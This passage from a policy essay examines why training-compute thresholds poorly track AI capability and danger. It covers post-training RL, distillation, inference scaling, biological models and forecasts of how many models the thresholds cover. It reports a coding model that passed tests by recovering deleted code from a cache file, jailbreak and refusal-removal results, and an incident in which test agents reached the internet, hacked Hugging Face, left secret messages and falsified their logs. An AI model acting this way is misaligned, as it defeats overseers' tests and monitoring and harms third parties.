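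Data may be the hardest part to control. MIRI expects its agreement to limit improvements in data quality only "to some extent", yet data accounted for most of the gain that Patel and Han measured. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a thousandth of the amount that would trigger the agreement's monitoring. Such small experiments may be a poor guide to training at 10^24 operations, but they don't require a large cluster.

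The test ban did not restrict research on calculations, guidance or fuzes. A compute cap without research controls would likewise leave developers free to improve their algorithms, and this could raise the general capability of every model they are still allowed to train.

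## Capability added after the main training run

The algorithmic gains described so far mostly arise in pre-training, the large first run. Afterwards, developers can train the model further on chosen tasks, train it on a stronger model's outputs, or let it use more computation on each task. Two models with the same pre-training compute can therefore have very different abilities. Companies would do all of this even without a compute threshold, because it is often the cheapest way to improve a product.

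An AI model can gain capability after its main training run, but a nuclear warhead's maximum yield depends on its design and on the material inside it when it leaves the factory. Crews can set some weapons to a lower yield, but they can't exceed the maximum by using the weapon differently.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A pre-trained model only continues text. Given a mathematics problem, it may solve it, or it may write more problems, as if continuing a list of textbook exercises. Developers first correct this by fine-tuning. They collect example requests with good responses, including worked solutions, and train the model to predict those responses token by token.

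Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need worked solutions, only a way to check answers. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the better attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives the formula for a widely used version. Each attempt i gets a reward R_i, and its advantage is

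advantage_i = R_i − mean(R)

where the mean covers all attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times, succeeds twice, and gets a reward of 1 for each success. The mean is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The procedure raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it in the others. Attempts that work through intermediate steps and catch errors succeed more often, so the model learns to write long chains of reasoning before it answers.

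If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems the model can solve only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, produces such problems for its coding model. Cursor has an agent delete a feature from a working program, asks the model to rebuild it, and uses the program's existing tests to decide the reward. It used 25 times as many artificial tasks for this model as for the previous one. The model sometimes solved tasks in ways Cursor didn't intend. In one case it recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file, and the tests couldn't distinguish this from writing the code itself.

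An operation in this stage does different work from one in pre-training. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides RL compute into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the results. Two runs with the same total can divide it very differently, and a larger model gets fewer attempts or updates from the same amount of compute. Wilhelm recommends that researchers publish the division along with the total.

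### What the later stage costs and adds

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent model to rely on this kind of training. In an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4o, its likely base model. Yet o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI thinks the same compute spent on more pre-training would barely have changed either score.

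OpenAI has not confirmed that GPT-4o was the base or published the compute, so the 10% is an informed guess. o1 also wrote much longer answers than GPT-4o, which used more compute on every question, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the longer answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for which there is better data, shows a similar pattern. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 10% when RL began to 71% after 8,000 steps. According to Epoch AI, the RL used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

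Epoch AI concludes that adding the two stages together makes compute a worse proxy for capability. If a base model needed 9.5 × 10^24 operations, reasoning training worth 5% of that would bring the total to just under 10^25. The model would stay below the European threshold, although its scores might rise by as much as o1's did. Using the same 5% for more pre-training would produce an identical total but almost no improvement. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of the total, so the distinction hardly mattered.

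Epoch AI also argues that changing the threshold won't be enough. Governments could lower it from time to time if only pre-training algorithms were improving, but nobody knows how much capability each kind of post-training adds per operation, or how the kinds interact. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises the state to be ready to replace the metric as well as update its value.

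The share of compute that goes into post-training has since grown, at least where developers have disclosed it. DeepSeek used 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million training chip-hours for post-training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A year later, its post-training budget for V3.2 exceeded 10% of the cost of pre-training. Cursor built its Composer models on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already trained and published. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from this base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). For Composer 2.5, handyai reported in *Model Drop* (2026) that Cursor's own share was 85%.

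| Model | Released | Compute after the main run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% of all chip-hours |
| OpenAI o1 | 2024 | Probably under 10% of the base model's pre-training compute |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | About 20% of the base model's pre-training compute |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% of the cost of pre-training |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | About 75% of the total |
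| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | 85% of the total |

If Kimi K2.5, the base model, supplied 15% of Composer 2.5's compute, the finished model took almost seven times as many operations to train as the base did. The published figure for the base would therefore greatly understate Composer 2.5's training compute.

The rows are not strictly comparable. Cursor's share for Composer 2 includes continued pre-training on code as well as RL. Shares of cost or chip-hours also overstate RL's share of operations, because RL keeps chips less busy. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training and only 5–20% in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, a chip performs half as many operations per hour in RL as in pre-training, so an RL stage that costs a tenth as much as pre-training may perform only a twentieth as many operations.

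Cursor is also an unusual case because it started from a base model that another company had paid for, so it had good reason to spend its own money on the later stages. A developer that pays for both pre-training and the later stages has to decide how to divide compute between them, and the research on the best division comes from very small systems. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess-playing language models of different sizes and tried many such divisions. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. In a simplified mathematical treatment, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pre-training keeps the largest share, and the best share for RL rises at first and then falls. Neither result supports a simple forecast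 that RL will use nearly all training compute.

### How far the base model limits the gain

The chess experiments also help explain what RL does to a model. Shen and colleagues pre-trained their models on human games, fine-tuned them on lines of possible moves, and then ran RL on puzzles in which the model earned a reward only if every move was right. In the early part of an RL run, before returns flatten, they describe the success rate as

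R = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

where C is the compute spent on RL, R_ref is the success rate at a reference amount C_ref, and B is the gain from each tenfold increase. A model with a lower pre-training loss reached a higher success rate for the same RL compute. B was larger for models that had seen more pre-training data, so those models started ahead and also improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with a billion parameters trained on mathematical text.

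In its *Composer 2 technical report*, Cursor found that a lower loss before reinforcement learning reliably led to a better coding agent afterwards. A limit on pre-training compute therefore also limits the capability developers can add later, which supports using compute as a proxy. The limit has less effect if developers can start from a strong existing base model.

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Shen and colleagues compared the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt with the chance of solving it at least once in sixteen. RL substantially raised the single-attempt rate, but in the larger models the sixteen-attempt rate barely changed and sometimes fell slightly. These models could therefore already solve many of the puzzles occasionally, and RL taught them to do so on the first try more often. Hard puzzles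 were a partial exception, since RL sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent before, though it also reinforced some wrong ones.

Making an ability reliable can add as much danger as creating it. A cyberattack with many steps, for example, fails if any one step goes wrong.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher writes solutions and the student learns to predict them, as in fine-tuning. A developer who controls both models can also use the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the single token it outputs.

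In a newer version, called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at each token by reducing

KL = Σ p_student × ln(p_student / p_teacher)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens and is zero when the two models agree. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it only 0.01, that token adds 0.5 × ln 50 ≈ 2.0 to the sum. The student therefore gets a precise correction at the point where it goes wrong. RL typically gives one reward for a whole attempt, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the model has to find by trial and error what it could copy from a teacher in distillation.

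DeepSeek measured how much ability a model keeps when it learns from another model's outputs. For V3.2, it trained separate specialists from a single base model in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search, using large amounts of RL for each. The specialists then wrote training data for a general model. Models trained on this data scored only marginally below the specialists in their own fields, and a further round of RL practically closed the gap. The general model did not have to repeat each specialist's long search for good solutions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same strategy for the next generation, using on-policy distillation to combine the specialists.

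Teacher and student in that case had the same base, so the result is about transferring expensive training, not shrinking a model. Students smaller than their teachers can also do well. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Language models then did much narrower work than today's, so those percentages may not apply to current models.

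The teacher model can belong to another company. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). DeepSeek-V3's post-training cost very little because the model got much of its reasoning ability from DeepSeek's own R1 series, whose training DeepSeek had paid for separately.

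A full account of a distilled model's compute would include training the student, running the teacher to produce the data, and training the teacher. Epoch AI observes that rules typically count only the first, although the European count also includes the compute used to generate the data. That amount can be substantial. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, it was about a quarter of the compute used for pre-training. But if the teacher's training were also counted, a hundred small students that learned from a teacher that took 10^26 operations to train would each wrongly appear to be a frontier model.

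Distillation requires a capable teacher model, so it mostly spreads existing abilities. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so test scores may exaggerate how much ability they have inherited. Epoch AI also expects that models below some number of parameters are too small for strong general abilities, whatever teacher is used.

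### More computation for each task

Developers and users can also get more from a finished model by spending more inference compute, the operations a model performs when somebody uses it. Generating or reading a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training on it takes. A model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2.5, would therefore need roughly

2 × (32 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^6) ≈ 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP

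to process 50 million tokens. This is about a three-millionth of the 10^25 operations at which the European threshold begins. The estimate leaves out the extra work that very long inputs require and the savings from storing results for reuse.

The most direct way to use more compute on a task is to let the model reason for longer. It can try an approach, run code, find a mistake and start again. When its record of the work grows too long, software replaces the older parts with a summary so the model can continue.

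Another method is repeated sampling, in which the model attempts the same task many times from the beginning. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Somebody still has to recognise the right answer. That is easy when the task is to break into a computer, because the attempt either works or doesn't, but hard when the task is to give medical advice. If the model has no chance of doing the task, more attempts won't help.

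Developers also organise copies of a model into teams. One copy divides up the work, others do the parts at the same time, and another checks and combines the results. A team finishes sooner and can do more than a single copy, but only if the task splits into parts that don't depend closely on one another.

### Success measured against tokens

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models with up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking exercise. Every doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did.

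With this pattern, each further improvement takes much more compute than the last. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The 25-fold increase in tokens adds 25 percentage points, and on the same curve, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the gain as a time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models tested, increasing the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens raised the horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. No model completed one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget, where the horizon grew about 60% more steeply over the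 year's releases.

Extra inference compute affects other kinds of work differently. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly at AISI, tested six models from 2025 and early 2026 on five benchmarks, with far larger inference budgets than testers normally allow.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (percentage points) |
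|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

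The gain on TerminalBench was small because the usual budget was already close to the new limit, and every model was still improving when it reached that limit. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large produced almost no gain. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where a model can test its own work, as in programming and hacking, and least where feedback is weak or absent.

Results also varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. The FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of a model's submissions was right, and in half of the runs they told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Hackers get similar feedback because they find out whether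 an attack has worked, but researchers do not have their answers marked in this way.

In their comparison, neither one long attempt nor several short parallel ones was always better. Parallel attempts did best on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. They did worst where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a set of program files, because each new attempt has to repeat all the earlier work.

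### Exchanging training for inference

The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated an exchange rate between training and inference from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both show scores on AIME. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase was therefore worth 30 points in inference and 16.5 in RL. To gain 60 points from RL alone, OpenAI would need to multiply its RL compute by

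10^(60/16.5) ≈ 4,300

Ord rounds the RL slope to half the inference slope, which makes the factor 10,000.

Suppose a developer has spent 10^22 operations on RL. By Ord's figure, matching a hundredfold increase in inference would take an RL run of 10^26 operations, which would reach the threshold in the American state laws. The developer could instead leave the model unchanged and have it write a million tokens per answer rather than ten thousand. With 32 billion active parameters, each long answer takes about 6.4 × 10^16 operations, so the larger training run would use less compute overall only after about 1.6 billion answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users might reach that number quickly. A group that wanted a thousand answers would use 6.4 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the compute for the training run.

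Epoch AI warns against relying on the 10,000 figure. The graphs contain few points, and OpenAI removed the numbers from their compute axes. In another study, a better RL method more than doubled the slope. Doubling the slope would reduce the factor in the example from 4,300 to about 66, less than the hundredfold increase in inference.

In AISI's results, using twenty times as many tokens made the time horizon seven times as long. The Llama models described earlier suggest that ten times the training compute lets a model handle tasks about four times as long, so a sevenfold increase would take about 25 times the training compute. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tasks and success rates, but it suggests that a user with a finished model can sometimes get a gain that would otherwise require a much larger training run.

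Gains from extra training and from longer inference don't always combine. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes RL on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with every attempt cut off after 8,000 tokens. The training raised the model's accuracy on AIME by 41.3 percentage points when it had 8,000 tokens to answer, but lowered it by 22.3 points when it had 64,000, because the model had learned to stop early. Training on easier problems, which the model could usually finish within the limit, preserved its ability to use a longer budget.

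### The cost of each use

A developer pays for training once, but somebody has to pay for inference on every task, which restricts who can use the largest budgets and how often. A single attempt still costs fairly little. AISI's runs of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes later AISI prices for runs of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated network: about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of those models completed the attack.

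Irregular, the company that ran hacking tests alongside AISI, proposes measuring the cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the token budget is very small, because almost nothing works. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mainly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. A user who wants to keep the cost per success low therefore has a reason to stop raising the budget well before the model's success rate reaches its maximum.

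The cost of a given level of capability also falls over time, by very roughly five- to tenfold a year according to Epoch AI, as chips get cheaper, models get smaller and reasoning gets shorter. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. High prices therefore delay the spread of an ability more than they prevent it. Epoch AI cautions that the decline may slow, and that benchmarks may make cheap models look better than they are.

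More training can lower the cost of using a model. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Cursor's Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an index of coding tasks at an average cost of $0.44 per task, while Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting scored 67 at $4.14. In effect, Cursor paid during training for some of the performance that Claude's customers pay for on each task.

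### Inference in the rules

The thresholds in force do not account for capability added after the main training run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) found that the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and the UK's emerging code do not address inference. Their thresholds depend on training compute, and none imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses afterwards. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois also base their thresholds on the number of operations used in training.

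Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can sample repeatedly or reason at length. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the flat curve for HealthBench shows that the reduction doesn't apply to every ability. If it applied to a dangerous one, a model trained exactly at MIRI's proposed cap could have that ability.

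There is a practical reason for leaving out inference compute. A large training run is a single project with an identifiable developer, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, often sent by programs. The same model may use a few hundred tokens to write a birthday message and fifty million to search for software flaws, but its training compute is the same in both cases.

Nuclear planners can also use repetition. Two warheads that each have a 50% chance of destroying a silo have a 75% chance together, by the same formula as for repeated sampling. But someone has to build the second warhead, and governments can count warheads, while a user who wants a second attempt from a model only has to pay for more tokens. Upgrades such as the W76's new fuze made existing warheads deadlier without changing their maximum yield, so measurements of yield remained valid, whereas a model's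 score holds only for the inference budget used to measure it.

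## Dangerous models below a limit and harmless models above it

Two equally capable models can differ greatly in the harm they make possible, so even a perfect measure of capability would not measure danger exactly. A compute limit will therefore let some dangerous models through and stop some harmless ones. Better estimates of capability would reduce these errors but not eliminate them.

### Why equally capable models differ in danger

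Training data largely determines which subjects a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. By the standard formula, each version took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. For some versions, they first removed text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of specialist terms to flag suspicious documents, and in one form of the filter they then used a trained classifier to select which of these to discard. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

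The filtered models did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, but scored about the same as the unfiltered model on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the models were slow to learn the missing knowledge. All of these versions would fall on the same side of a compute threshold.

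Neither the filtered nor the unfiltered models were close to being dangerous. A model of this size is weak by current standards, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure the ability to make a weapon. The filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone put in the prompt, so giving them a search tool would restore part of the risk. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because people attack software with much the same skills they use to write and repair it.

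Safeguards can change what a finished model will do for its users without changing the model's training compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without extra protection to 4.4% when separate classifiers screened the prompts and answers.

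Such screening works only while the developer controls access. A company that keeps a model's parameters private can watch for misuse and close accounts. Once it publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the classifiers and train away its refusals. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish trained away the refusals of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with one graphics chip and less than $200. Afterwards the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests.

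Danger also depends on what a model is connected to. A model that only answers questions does harm mainly through the people who act on its answers. The same model running as an agent with a command line and an internet connection can break into a computer itself.

None of these differences has much effect on the number of training operations. Yield also leaves out a lot, but any 150 kt weapon could devastate a city, while some very large models might have no dangerous use.

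### The four outcomes of a fixed limit

| | Below the limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | Miss | Correct catch |
| Harmless model | Correct pass | False catch |

A limit on training compute can allow a dangerous model and prohibit a harmless one. Suppose a limit of 10^26 operations was well chosen for the methods of its day. Some years later, a developer trains a general model with 3 × 10^25 operations and methods that are ten times as efficient. Its effective compute is 3 × 10^26, three times the level the limit was meant to prevent, but the limit allows it because the raw count is less than a third of 10^26. Another developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model on weather data. The limit prohibits this model, although it can only forecast storms, because its raw count is twice the number allowed.

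Moving the limit can't fix both errors. Training the harmless weather model takes almost seven times as many operations as training the dangerous model, so any limit low enough to cover the dangerous model also covers the weather model.

Real weather models use much less training compute. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a leading model from 2023, on 32 of its chips for about four weeks. Even at the chips' peak speed, that is only about 2 × 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the hypothetical run. Catching harmless models like these is therefore a problem for the future, or for very low limits such as the 10^22 operations at which MIRI's proposed agreement would require advance approval.

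The laws in force would not catch the invented weather model either, because they don't rely on compute alone. Under California's SB 53, a model counts as a frontier model only if it is also a foundation model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines that as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The EU's duties likewise apply only to general-purpose models. MIRI's cap has no such test, though the executive council could vote to exempt a field.

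A generality test excludes some harmless models that a compute limit alone would cover, but it also excludes some dangerous ones. A model trained only on virus genomes would probably fail California's test for the same reason as the weather model, even if its training used 10^27 operations.

The nuclear limit also prohibits some peaceful uses. Under the companion treaty of 1976, a single 200 kt explosion to dig a canal is as illegal as a 200 kt weapon test. That rule is easier to defend than a ban on large weather models, because a peaceful explosion can teach designers much of what a weapon test of the same size would. Training a weather model would teach a developer something about running large clusters, but the model couldn't help with a cyberattack.

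### Specialised biological models

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. The order's drafters thus assumed that a biological model could deserve attention at a thousandth of the compute. The lower threshold ended with the rest of the order in January 2025, and California's law has no equivalent.

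Biological models learn in much the same way as language models. A genome model predicts the next base in a strand of DNA instead of the next word, and in doing so it learns which sequences living things tend to have. A researcher can then use it to generate new sequences or to estimate whether a mutation is harmful.

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion bases. The usual formula gives

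6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

A training run of about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP is 22 times the revoked biological threshold, but less than a quarter of the European threshold and about 1/45 of California's. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about half as much compute, 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

Smaller models can already design working viruses. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used two versions of Evo, each with 7 billion parameters, to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built several hundred of the designs in the laboratory, and sixteen produced working viruses. The version trained on more data used 2.4 trillion bases, which puts its training compute at about 10^23 FLOP.

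These viruses do not infect people, and King and colleagues needed a laboratory and considerable expertise to find the few designs that worked. Evo 2's developers also left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, to weaken the model in the most dangerous area. Evo 2 is therefore not a proven example of a dangerous model below the limit. But the experiment shows that a model can design working viruses at a scale where no general-purpose model would worry anyone, and that a threshold suitable for chatbots is far too high for biological models.

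A low threshold for biology also covers harmless models, since most biological models are meant for medicine or basic research. Evo 2's training data excluded certain viruses, but the model would have been above the old threshold with or without them.

### The Hugging Face incident and California's law

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 was already in force, but California concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident. People have suggested at least three reasons: the compute threshold, the definition of a reportable incident, and the fact that OpenAI was still testing one of the models. The incident is an example of a compute limit missing a dangerous model only if the first reason is correct.

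The word "threshold" causes some of the confusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. Either remark could sound like a reference to 10^26 operations, but the office later talked about incidents rather than compute, explaining that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

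The compute threshold could still matter in principle, because the law requires a developer to report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models but only encourages reports about smaller ones. KQED reported that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. The officials Mission Local quoted gave no compute figure for either.

The definition of a critical safety incident is a much better explanation. It covers four situations:

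- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

For the second, a catastrophic risk has the same scale as in New York's act: more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage. Nobody has reported harm on that scale, or any physical injury, from the Hugging Face hack, so the first three situations don't apply.

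Legislators amended the bill to narrow the definition, limiting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) contrasts this with New York's bill, which also covered incidents that might lead to serious harm.

The fourth situation is harder to dismiss because it requires no injury. Mission Local reports that an independent investigation by METR found that the agents left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill. The state's conclusion therefore depends on whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

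The third explanation comes from OpenAI's own request to change the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. SB 53 already covers at least some unreleased models. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, and incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use. Only the public transparency report isn't required until release. However, the incident rules might not cover a partly trained model, because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

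The state's proposed reforms also point to the incident definition. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The report recommends wider incident reporting and independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment. It also recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, which could extend the rules to smaller models, but the main recommendations in the announcement don't mention a lower compute threshold. Two days earlier, LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was suing OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack.

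The incident is therefore poor evidence that 10^26 is too high. With the same definition, the state could have set the threshold at 10^24 and still received no report. The incident shows that a compute threshold determines only which models a law applies to, and that a serious event can go unreported because of other parts of the law.

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, so the law would not require a report even if one of those models escaped control and somebody died. In the law's opening findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

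### How many models a fixed limit catches

The number of models above any fixed threshold grows quickly because developers keep training models with more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed the European and American thresholds by the end of 2028.

They began by estimating growth in the total compute available for AI. One earlier forecast put this growth at 3.4-fold a year, while the compute used to train notable models had grown 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for an average of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the total compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

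In the last step, Kumar and Manning divided this training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% went into models within a factor of ten of the largest, and they assumed that later years would follow a similar pattern. They varied the largest model's share of the year's training compute between 5% and 50%. The smaller this share, the more models of similar size the remaining compute could train.

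| Threshold | Public models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that stays at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of only 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028.

The number of models that the laws would cover may differ from the forecasts. Some of the forecast models will be available only in countries such as China, and others may generate images or video without being general-purpose. Companies that modify existing models could add to the total. The underlying database includes only notable models, which probably makes the forecasts too low. If developers continue to get more from less compute, as Anthropic has, they may release fewer very large models than past trends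 suggest.

The forecasts also don't show how many of the 165 models will be harmless. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is one example of a large model judged to pose little extra risk. Meta trained it with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictional chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had only the internet and others also had the model, but having the model made no significant difference to their plans. In a separate study with 62 volunteers, the model gave no significant help with hacking.

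MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 training operations would wrongly catch OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which MIRI estimates exceeds it. OpenAI trained copies of the model to be good at biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could achieve once its parameters were public. OpenAI concluded that even these copies did not reach the level it classifies as high risk.

Both assessments come from the developers, who wanted to release the models, and better tools might later draw more capability out of either one. MIRI would also object that its cap is meant to prevent superintelligence, and that a safety margin means stopping some harmless models. Still, these are two of the more carefully tested models of their size, and the tests found little danger.

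A model trained with just over 10^25 operations in 2028 may be much more capable than Llama 3.1. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it will fall about 58-fold between April 2025 and the end of 2028. A run of 10^25 operations would then produce a model as capable as one trained with almost 6 × 10^26 operations using the methods of April 2025. Only two public models had passed 10^26 by that month. The fixed threshold would cover more models each year, but the weakest of them would also be more capable each year.

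Whether these later models are false catches depends on what makes a capability dangerous. If a model is dangerous once it can help an amateur make a pathogen, a growing share of the models above the line will be dangerous. But if defences improve along with the frontier, for example because companies use stronger models to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers do, a given level of hacking skill becomes less dangerous over time. The second argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biology, since software companies can send out a fix in days and nobody can improve people's immunity that quickly.

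### Moving the line to 10^25

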